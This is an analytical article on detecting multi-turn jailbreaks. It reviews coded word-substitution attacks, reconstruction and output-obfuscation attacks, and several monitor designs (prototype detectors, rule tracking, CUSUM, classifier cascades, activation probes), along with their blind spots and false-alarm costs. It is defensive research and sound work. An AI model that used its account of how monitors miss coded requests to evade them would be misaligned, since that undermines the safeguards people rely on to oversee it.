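A likely explanation is that the guardrails react to sensitive words. In these attacks each definition is a separate message, and a dangerous word is hard to miss in a message of only two words. This would explain why the GPT-3.5 guardrails did worse when given the conversation history, since the word stands out less in a longer text. It also fits the single-prompt results, where the GPT-4 judge missed 14.1% of attacks with the same wording. Splitting a prompt also gives a guardrail more chances to raise a flag, which would have a similar effect. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that the guardrails often relied on shortcuts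 such as harmful-seeming words.

The harmless controls support much of this explanation. The GPT-4 judge flagged only 2.1% of the completely harmless conversations, which used the same format as the attacks, so the format alone can't explain the detections. Adding toxic words to requests with a benign purpose raised the figure to 35.7%. Nearly two-thirds of those conversations still passed, while no attack did, so toxic words can't fully explain the detections either. The last message may also have helped the judge, because it specified in plain words how the answer should begin. For a harmful request, that opening could be revealing by itself.

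An attacker who refers back with a pronoun, or establishes a meaning through repeated use, doesn't have to put a dangerous word in an isolated definition. The perfect scores against explicit codes are therefore weak evidence of how well these defenses detect those two methods.

### The same attacks in 2026

History helped in a newer test on the same data. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained a small text encoder to place harmful inputs close to each other and far from harmless ones. They then grouped the examples of each kind into clusters and used the center of each cluster as a prototype. A new input gets the score

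p = exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)),

where d_h is its distance from the nearest harmful prototype, d_b its distance from the nearest benign one, and T a setting that controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. An input equally far from both scores 0.5.

The test replayed 896 conversations from the Gibbs data, 568 of them harmful, one user message at a time. The detector scored either the newest message or all the user's messages so far, and a single flag again counted as a block.

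| Input to the detector | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Flagged without toxic words | Flagged with toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest message | 6.34% | 51.22% | 28.57% | 75.00% |
| All user messages so far | 4.23% | 21.95% | 0% | 45.00% |

Reading the conversation history cut false positives by more than half and slightly reduced misses. It eliminated false positives on the 168 harmless conversations without toxic words. The 72 remaining false positives all came from the 160 conversations that had toxic words but a benign purpose.

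Part of the improvement may come from the detector's threshold, which the researchers chose using complete prompts. A conversation looks more like a complete prompt as it grows, but a single definition never does. A detector tuned for isolated messages might have done better in the first condition. The threshold can matter a great deal, as a standard classifier using the same encoder flagged every conversation, harmful or not, with and without history.

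The drop in false positives is the sturdier of the two results. Qiu and Li saved five successive versions of the encoder as they refined it, and history reduced false positives in all five. Misses fell in three versions and rose in the other two. (The version before refinement flagged everything.)

The detector had also been trained on examples from the same data set. Qiu and Li used different goals for training and testing, but the attacks share a template. When they instead trained the detector on WildGuardMix, a general collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on the complete coded prompts, it missed 11.27% of attacks and flagged 42.07% of harmless prompts. Training on the coded data lowered the share of missed attacks only slightly, to 9.86%, but reduced the share of harmless prompts flagged to 10.98%.

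The detector can get these results without decoding anything, as long as harmful conversations tend to contain different words from harmless ones. Its high error rate on benign conversations with toxic words suggests that it relies heavily on this difference. A better test of decoding would use pairs of conversations that share the same definitions and differ only in the last message, which determines whether the decoded request is harmful.

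### Joining the messages or learning from them

The simplest way for a monitor to use the history is to join all the messages into one text and judge that, as Qiu and Li's detector did. This discards nothing, but judging a long conversation takes a lot of compute, so designers look for ways to compress or shorten the history.

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler trained a model to do the compression. Their system encodes each message separately into a short numerical summary. A second network compares the summaries in order and can also go back to the individual words of any message. Access to the words matters for detecting a code, since a summary of a definition could easily lose the exact word that the user redefined.

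They trained the system on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages joined | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three separate analyses, any of which can flag | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Full learned model | 92.1% | 2.8% |

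The fairest comparison is between the full model and the averaged summaries, because both use the same type of encoder and training data. Averaging treats a conversation as an unordered set of messages, and it lowered recall by more than 16 points. Keeping the comparison of summaries but removing access to individual words lowered recall by only about a point, but raised the false-positive rate from 2.8% to 5.1%.

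The other rows are less informative. In the first, Llama received only the last four messages, including the assistant's, so the row doesn't show how well joining the whole conversation works. In the birdhouse example, that limit would leave out the first definition and probably the second. The comparison with Claude is between a specialized detector and a general model without the same training. More than half of the test jailbreaks were synthetic and used strategies that the training set also covers. Hu and colleagues removed close duplicates, but the detector could still have learned what such attacks look like.

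The test included only 111 coded requests, taken from the Gibbs data. They make up 1.9% of the jailbreaks, so the detector could have missed every one and still reached a recall of 92.1%. Hu and colleagues don't report how many it caught. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 messages, counting the assistant's, and the first 256 tokens of each. If a user gave a definition and then chatted for a dozen turns, the detector would no longer have the definition, but the protected model would.

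### Tracking a conversation with rules

A monitor can also follow explicit rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe a system that records 15 kinds of fact about each turn, such as whether the user states a harmful objective, asks to continue, or receives procedural detail. Fixed text patterns identify the facts, with no trained model involved. Ten rules then specify which combinations count as a violation. One of them is

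F(harmful objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ Q)).

F means "at some turn" and X means "at the next turn". Q stands for a reply that gives substantive, specific help and doesn't refuse. The rule matches if a user states a harmful objective at some turn, asks the model to continue at the next, and gets such a reply. Four of the rules cover a single turn and six cover two consecutive turns. Some of the facts carry information forward from earlier turns, so a rule can refer to an objective stated much earlier.

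The system holds each reply until it has checked the rules. If a rule matches, the system can report which turns and phrases triggered it, and a reviewer can replay the decision. Learned detectors rarely offer either.

On three sets of conversations, SpecGuard had a recall of 98.4%, 96.9% and 90.7%, with false-positive rates of 2.8%, 10.7% and 3.6%. Four open guard models that judged each turn separately had false-positive rates of 0.2% to 7.6%, but none had a recall above 63%. Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard's six cross-turn rules added 25, 172 and 184 correct detections on the three sets, or roughly 1, 9 and 11 points of recall, and that its four single-turn rules found the rest. Most of SpecGuard's advantage over the guard models must therefore come from something other than tracking the history, such as the choice of facts or the requirement that the reply contain real help.

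The cross-turn rules were still worth having. They added only 1, 14 and 5 false positives, a very good trade.

SpecGuard would probably struggle to detect a request hidden by a well-chosen word substitution. Its rules can link a request to an objective from an earlier turn, but only if its text patterns match that objective, and Li and colleagues describe no step that reverses a substitution. A message that defines a code word doesn't state an objective, and a later request that uses the word, such as one for a "birdhouse", contains no harmful term. SpecGuard would have its best chance if the model dropped the code and replied in plain words. None of the three data sets is built around word substitution, so this prediction is untested.

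### Why adding up scores fails

Another approach is to score every turn for signs of harm and keep a running total. This works well when an attack leaves a little evidence in each turn. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested it with a standard statistical rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0.

Here ℓᵢ is the evidence from turn i, positive if the turn's score is more typical of harmful conversations and negative if it is more typical of harmless ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the total G reaches a threshold. The max keeps G from falling below zero, so an attacker can't use a long harmless opening to offset later evidence of harm.

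Suppose the threshold is 3. If every turn of an attack is mildly suspicious and adds 1, the alarm goes off at the third turn. In the birdhouse conversation, each message looks like ordinary talk and might add −0.5. Since the total can't fall below zero, it would stay at zero even after a hundred such turns. Adding up scores can amplify weak evidence of an attack, but only if individual turns contain some.

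The addition isn't really to blame. For a whole conversation, the evidence is exactly

log [P(m₁, …, mₙ | harmful) / P(m₁, …, mₙ | harmless)] = Σᵢ log [P(mᵢ | m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁, harmful) / P(mᵢ | m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁, harmless)],

which is a sum over messages. But each term depends on the earlier messages. A request to build a birdhouse is innocent on its own and may be damning after three definitions, so its term should be large. A monitor that scores the request in isolation leaves out the condition, and the evidence goes with it.

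Pratap and colleagues ran the rule on 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open models, using attacks that split a harmful goal across the turns. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those, a recall of 12.11%. It also raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474, a false-positive rate of 15.1%. An alarm was slightly less likely when an attack had worked than when it hadn't. The monitor raised alarms in 12.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1, where attacks succeeded most often (75.7%), but in 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4, where only 21.0% of attacks succeeded.

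The monitor did badly on this test, but it may not do worse than chance on real traffic. The 3,474 "clean" conversations came from the same attack runs as the jailbroken ones, and flagging a failed attack is hardly a mistake. The monitor could flag far fewer than 15.1% of ordinary harmless conversations, but measuring that rate would require testing it on them.

The auditors also chose the running total themselves. The monitor they adapted judges the whole conversation after every turn, and its developers hadn't specified how to accumulate evidence. It had a reported success rate of 93% in the original tests, which used a different set of attacks. Pratap and colleagues think those attacks contained more suspicious individual steps. They also pooled results from keyword-based and language-model scoring of turns, so the better method may have done considerably better than 12%. The audit shows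 how per-turn scoring can fail, but not that every monitor that runs after each turn will fail this badly.

### Flags that come too early or too late

Recall gives a monitor credit for flagging a harmful conversation at any point. That can be misleading for agents, which act during the conversation and may do something irreversible. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore propose counting only flags that fall within a "harm window":

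W = [E, O_exec].

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and O_exec is the action that accomplishes the harmful goal. A flag counts as early if it comes before E and late if it comes after O_exec.

In the surprise party example, suppose the "harm" is the guest of honor finding out. The user asks an agent for the guest list at message 5. At message 12 the agent agrees to email her about the party, and at message 15 it does so. The window runs from message 12 to message 15. A flag at message 5 would interrupt someone who has only asked for a guest list, and a flag at message 17 would come after she has read the email.

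Ordinary recall is the sum of three parts:

recall = early + timed + late.

A monitor that flags 90 of 100 harmful conversations has a recall of 90%, but if 40 of those flags are early and 20 are late, only 30 came at a useful time. Early flags may also mean that the monitor is reacting to something other than the harm, such as a sensitive topic.

Pramod and colleagues built a set of about 6,200 agent conversations to measure this. Some contain decomposition attacks, and others contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in a tool result such as an email. The set also has 1,644 conversations that copy a harmful one up to a certain message and then have the agent refuse. These can expose a monitor that responds to the user's request and ignores what the agent does.

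Of the 17 monitor setups tested, the ones that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 for decomposition attacks and 0.99 for prompt injection. (AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet for decomposition attacks, every monitor was poor at placing its flag within the correct window of messages. The median window was 10 messages long for decomposition and only 2 for prompt injection, so a narrow window doesn't explain the poor placement. A more likely reason is that harm builds up gradually in a decomposed task, so there is no obvious moment for the monitor to react.

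The harm window also changes how to read the earlier results for coded requests, because Gibbs et al. and Qiu and Li counted a flag on any message as a block. If a guardrail flagged a definition because it contained a dangerous word, the attack counted as blocked even though the user hadn't yet asked for anything. A novelist who defined a word the same way would have been blocked at the same point.

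The window is too strict for an ordinary chatbot. The first harmful commitment is usually the answer, so a monitor that blocks the last user message before the model replies would count as early and get no credit, even though that is when a developer would want the block. Pramod and colleagues designed the measure for monitors that judge an agent's actions, and a version for chat would probably have to start the window at the message that completes the request.

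### Training the model on conversations

Developers can also train the protected model itself to resist multi-turn attacks, without a separate monitor. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose one such method in *X-Boundary*. They found that earlier defenses could make a model more robust to these attacks but also made it refuse more harmless requests. They argue that those defenses disrupted the model's internal representations of safe requests that lie close to those of harmful ones. X-Boundary pushes the safe and harmful representations apart before erasing the harmful ones, so that it damages fewer of the safe ones.

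Li and colleagues quote results for X-Boundary alongside SpecGuard's. On SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn safety dialogues, X-Boundary had a recall of 83.0% and a false-positive rate of 9.4%. For a trained model, the false-positive rate is presumably the share of harmless conversations it refused, here about one in eleven. Circuit Breaker, an earlier method that also alters representations, had a recall of 80.2% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. On SafeMTData, which consists of attacks that approach a harmful goal through related topics, X-Boundary had a recall of 81.3% and a false-positive rate of 9.1%, compared with 79.7% and 8.4% for Circuit Breaker. By these figures, the newer method caught slightly more attacks but refused slightly more harmless conversations, so the trade-off improved little. The figures come from earlier papers with their own test procedures, so small differences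 between the methods may not mean much, and neither method can be ranked against SpecGuard.

Training has an advantage over an outside monitor against coded requests, because the protected model must decode a request to answer it, while a monitor may lack the definitions or be too weak to apply them. But the training has to act on the decoded meaning. The attacks in SafeMTData use words in their usual senses, so a model that learns to refuse them may still miss a harmful meaning that emerges only in its later layers.

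## What does monitoring every conversation cost?

Monitoring every conversation can take very little extra computing. A system that Anthropic described in January 2026 adds about 1% to the cost of running one of its larger models. False alarms are harder to limit because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, and many legitimate questions about biology or computer security closely resemble harmful ones.

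### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. (The 100 is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.) A monitor with a recall of 80% catches 80 of them. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
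|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | about 50,000 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |

If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Better recall hardly changes this. If a monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 5%, still only 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at 80% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one harmless conversation in 12,500.

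Many research monitors are far from that. Hu and colleagues' learned monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.8%, which would produce about 28,000 false alarms here if ordinary traffic resembled its test set.

The burden of a false alarm depends on how the developer handles it. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, 50,000 false alarms take about 4,200 hours and 500 take about 42. If each alarm blocks the user automatically, nobody has to review it, but 50,000 people don't get an answer. The developer can also have a better classifier check each alarm, which resolves most false alarms with little extra work and without users noticing.

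### One check per turn

The table counts one decision per conversation, but a deployed monitor usually makes a decision at every turn. As in the earlier message-filter example, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, with independent errors, would flag about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations. Keeping the rate for whole conversations at 0.05% would require an error rate per turn of about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

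In practice, errors cluster in certain conversations. A toxicology student may set off the monitor at every turn, while someone planning a holiday never does. If the errors were completely dependent on each other, the monitor would wrongly flag only 1% of conversations, so the true rate is somewhere between 1% and 18%.

Reading the whole history probably makes false alarms cluster more, because the text that caused one is still there at the next turn. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes this effect for a model released in June 2026. When a safety check blocks a request, the conversation moves to a less capable model. A user who switches back may be moved again if the original request is still in the conversation, so the page suggests editing the earlier message.

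A published rate of 0.05% per message could therefore mean anything from 0.05% to 1% of twenty-turn conversations.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what a deployed monitor costs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to judge the user's input and another to judge the model's output. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. A language model wrote training examples from these rules, and the researchers translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreaks to them.

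Participants in a bounty program spent more than 3,000 estimated hours testing an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

The researchers then extended the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. In automated tests on questions about chemical weapons, the improved system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It increased computation by 23.7% and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is fairly uncertain because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals increased more for questions related to chemistry.

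Almost all of the estimated computing cost came from the input classifier, because Sharma and colleagues based their estimate on the price per token and inputs were much longer than replies. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens, roughly 32 times the average reply of about 600. The inputs were presumably so long because they included earlier messages and documents.

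This matters for any monitor that reads the whole conversation. If each turn adds k tokens and the monitor starts again from the beginning at each of n turns, it processes

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

tokens. For twenty turns of 500 tokens, that is 105,000, compared with 10,000 for a message filter. Caching, which stores the computations for text the monitor has already processed, avoids most of the repetition. The monitor then needs to process only the new tokens, although each of them still draws on the earlier ones.

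### Why two separate filters missed coded requests

The input classifier received everything the user had written, and its training data included attempts to set up a code. The output classifier received only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor system, describes two kinds of attack that exploited this division.

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and has the model put them together. The input classifier then has to find and join the pieces too. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by using harmless names for sensitive chemicals.

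The birdhouse code shows why the second attack works against an output-only filter. Suppose the model answers that a good birdhouse begins with a clear question and ends with a list of references. The advice is odd, but nothing in it identifies the subject. Someone who has read the definitions knows that it's about academic papers. If the input classifier fails to flag the definitions, the output classifier can't make up for that, because it never receives them.

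Two good filters can therefore both miss a request whose harm is clear only when the input and output are read together. Lowering the filters' thresholds would catch some of these requests, but mostly by blocking a larger number of unusual texts, whether or not they are harmful.

### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone, then checks the reply together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens, as the model writes. The researchers did this without special training by continuing to run an existing input classifier through the reply.

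The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two separate filters. The old output filter was a small model, while the exchange classifier used a larger one, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, to process the output as well as the input.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to attack them with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query.

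With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would account for 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. Attack times also suggest that the exchange classifier is more robust, but they come from even fewer cases. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions, taking 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The two systems also protected different models, though the researchers don't expect this to have mattered much.

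The better reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that it has the information needed to decode a reply, although the paper gives no results for coded requests alone.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations are obviously harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Anthropic therefore put a smaller classifier in front, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them.

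The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one. If the large one costs 1 per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Overall, the new system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but the cascade was not the main reason. A newer model for the second stage and more efficient software had already reduced the cost threefold, which leaves a factor of roughly two for the cascade.

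A cascade also lets the small classifier wrongly flag one exchange in ten without annoying users, because a flag only sends the exchange to the large classifier for a second check. A harmless user gets a refusal only if the large classifier makes a mistake too.

The disadvantage is that an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the large one. If the first stage forwards a share r₁ of attacks and the second catches a share r₂ of those, the cascade's recall is r₁ × r₂, which is 81% when both shares are 90%. A coded request only has to look harmless to the small classifier, which may be unable to apply a definition that the large one would apply correctly. Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to forward the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data, but the paper doesn't break these attacks down by type.

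OpenAI used a different first stage in 2025. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier determined whether a text concerned a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second classifier that used more compute then examined the texts flagged by the first. A topic filter should work well for plain requests, but to identify the topic of a coded one, it would need the definitions and the ability to use them.

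Testers in the bounty program found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against Anthropic's cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions. However, experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore show how hard the system was to break for the program's participants, and a better-equipped attacker could still break it.

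### Reading what the model has already computed

The remaining cost came mostly from the small classifier, which had to process every exchange from scratch. But the protected model has already processed the same text. A linear probe reuses the resulting activations. At each token t it computes a score

z_t = W·ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t contains the model's activations at that token, and training sets W and b. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper puts the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

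A single token can produce a high score by accident, and one false alarm is enough to stop a reply. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average score of the last 16 tokens. If the threshold is 0.5, one token scoring 8 among 15 scoring −2 doesn't trigger an alarm, because the average is about −1.4. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 do trigger one, even though no single score is unusually high. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

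Training was also difficult because each example has one label for the entire exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's score toward 50%, since one of the two is labeled harmful. Anthropic instead weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Tokens that look harmless then get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty.

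That is also the right behavior for a coded request. The score should rise only when a later message or the reply makes the meaning of "birdhouse" harmful, not when the user merely defines the word.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the large classifier and better than the small one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The separate classifiers' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with the probe's, so combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

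Anthropic suggests that probes are also harder to evade, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. This is plausible for an attack that disguises only the answer, but less certain for a code that keeps the model from recognizing the harm.

### The combined system

In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those, the system combined both scores:

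z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The classifier can thus override a mildly suspicious probe score, but a very high score still affects the decision. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", recording its decisions without enforcing them. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused |
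|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system was more than 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model if the second-stage classifier stayed the same.

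The company also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87% from the first generation, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement. The first figure is an increase in the refusal rate, measured on a sample of conversations in 2025, and the second is the share of queries refused in later traffic. When the researchers rebuilt the old design with their newer methods, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the new design itself reduced refusals by about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones did. Probes greatly reduced the amount of computation but not the number of false alarms.

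The evidence that the three newer designs are more robust is stronger when their results are pooled. Testers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against them, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate filters. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the newer designs about 4.5% of the time. But Anthropic changed half of the questions and raised the rewards between the earlier and later tests, so the conditions weren't the same.

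All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary users ask about anything close to them, which makes a low false-positive rate easier to achieve. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that false positives can rise quickly under a different policy. Using the same improved method, they trained one system on rules about chemical weapons and another on the rules from the bounty program, which covered all four kinds of weapon. The first increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the second had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. A monitor for fraud, harassment or hacking would have to classify far more legitimate conversations that come close to breaking its rules.

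### Before the first word or during the answer

A developer also has to decide when the monitor runs. If it checks the user's message before the model answers, it can block a harmful reply before any of it reaches the user, but the user has to wait, and the monitor has to interpret the request without access to the reply.

Holding back the whole reply until a monitor has read it would give the monitor the most information, but it would make a chatbot feel slow. At 50 tokens per second, an average reply of 600 tokens takes 12 seconds to write, and the user would see nothing during that time.

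The usual compromise is to show the reply as the model writes it and stop if the monitor flags it. Anthropic found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable only once the model began to reassemble the pieces in its reply. The same should be true of a coded request if the model answers without using the code.

When the output classifier stops a reply partway through, the user has already read the beginning. Sharma and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting off 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. In 117 cases, or 1.17%, the part already shown was harmful by itself. The system never blocked another 3.3% of the attempts. Late stops were therefore a smaller problem than missed attacks, at least for questions that need longer answers. A single password or chemical name would be revealed after a few tokens.

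The check during output also has many more chances to go wrong, because each batch of tokens can trigger a false alarm and the system can't undo a decision to stop. The risk accumulates as it does over the turns of a long conversation, which is the main reason for averaging the probe's scores.

Ordinary software faults can undo the protection that monitoring provides. During the first bounty program, one report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm. A monitor can also be off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in which the company's biological-weapons classifiers didn't cover exchanges with contractors. Neither failure would show up in a classifier's recall or false-positive rate.

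### Google's probes and the problem of length

Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) attributes this choice to cost. Using a language model as capable as the protected one to monitor every exchange could double the cost of computing, while a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. The paper's tests cover only the input, not the reply.

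Prompt length was the hardest problem. A harmful request can be a few words in a prompt of almost a million tokens, and the probe has to reduce the scores of all those tokens to a single number. The table shows the results for three ways of doing this.

| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
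| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging the scores across all tokens dilutes the attack's signal until it disappears. Taking the highest score preserves the signal, but a long prompt has many tokens that can score high by accident. The method in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, also learns which tokens deserve more weight. Training directly on long prompts was another solution, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

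Even finding the highest score may not be enough to detect a coded request in a long conversation, for the same reason that running totals fail.

Harmless conversations about security produced many more false alarms than ordinary prompts did. Kramár and colleagues wrote synthetic conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
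|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.1% | 20.9% |

The percentages for the security conversations are all consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations. If so, the probe flagged 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 12, so their exact ranking means little. But all of these monitors did far worse on this set than on ordinary prompts. The attacks in this set escalated over several turns until they were openly malicious, so a coded request would probably be harder to catch.

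Google's researchers also combined the two types of monitor. They used the probe's decision when its confidence was high and Gemini 2.5 Flash's decision in the remaining 8% or so of cases. The combination had a slightly lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Determined attackers remain a problem. When a model rewrote harmful requests as stories to get past the monitors, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

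To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as the share of missed attacks. Because attacks are rare, these weights would still treat one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms. Among the million conversations from the earlier example, one percentage point of false positives is 10,000 people, and ten percentage points of missed attacks is 10 conversations. They consider occasional false alarms on legitimate security questions acceptable and gave them much less weight.

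### Fable 5 and deliberate overblocking

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It considered the model capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it added classifiers for both fields. Two more classifiers target attempts to copy the model's abilities and certain kinds of AI development. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were conservative, sometimes caught harmless requests, and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

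A rate just under 5% would mean almost 50,000 of every million sessions. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, because it counts sessions instead of queries and covers more topics. It also includes requests that Anthropic meant to block. Still, the difference shows that the rate for weapons topics is a poor guide to the rate under a broader policy.

Most of these users still get an answer. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, an older or less capable Claude model responds instead by default, and the user is notified. A false alarm therefore does much less harm than a refusal would, which probably explains why the company tolerated so many. Developers who use the model through its API have to set up the switch to another model themselves.

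According to Anthropic, the checks cover everything the model reads, including the user's messages, files, search results and stored memory. A monitor that sees all of this should have the definitions it needs to interpret a coded request. It can also block a user because a web page contains a sentence that the user never typed or read.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the overblocking a "safety margin". The company sets the threshold so that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who finds a small weakness may then reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic published the post after Amazon researchers reported getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more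 than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A safety margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as uses that the classifiers should allow, so blocking them is a mistake. But it deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, because the conversation doesn't show whether the tester has permission. Blocking an honest tester therefore follows the rules, and a low false-positive rate measured against those rules doesn't count it.

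Better rules can remove much of the burden, as they did for biology questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of these blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. With advice from outside experts, the researchers had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then used it to generate new training data. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and drug design remain blocked, so the company still doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research. The announcement doesn't include how often the classifier triggered before or after the change, or whether it missed more attacks afterwards.

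False alarms are also harder to correct when users can't notice them. Anthropic's safeguards on AI development were invisible at first, but the company made them visible after complaints. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

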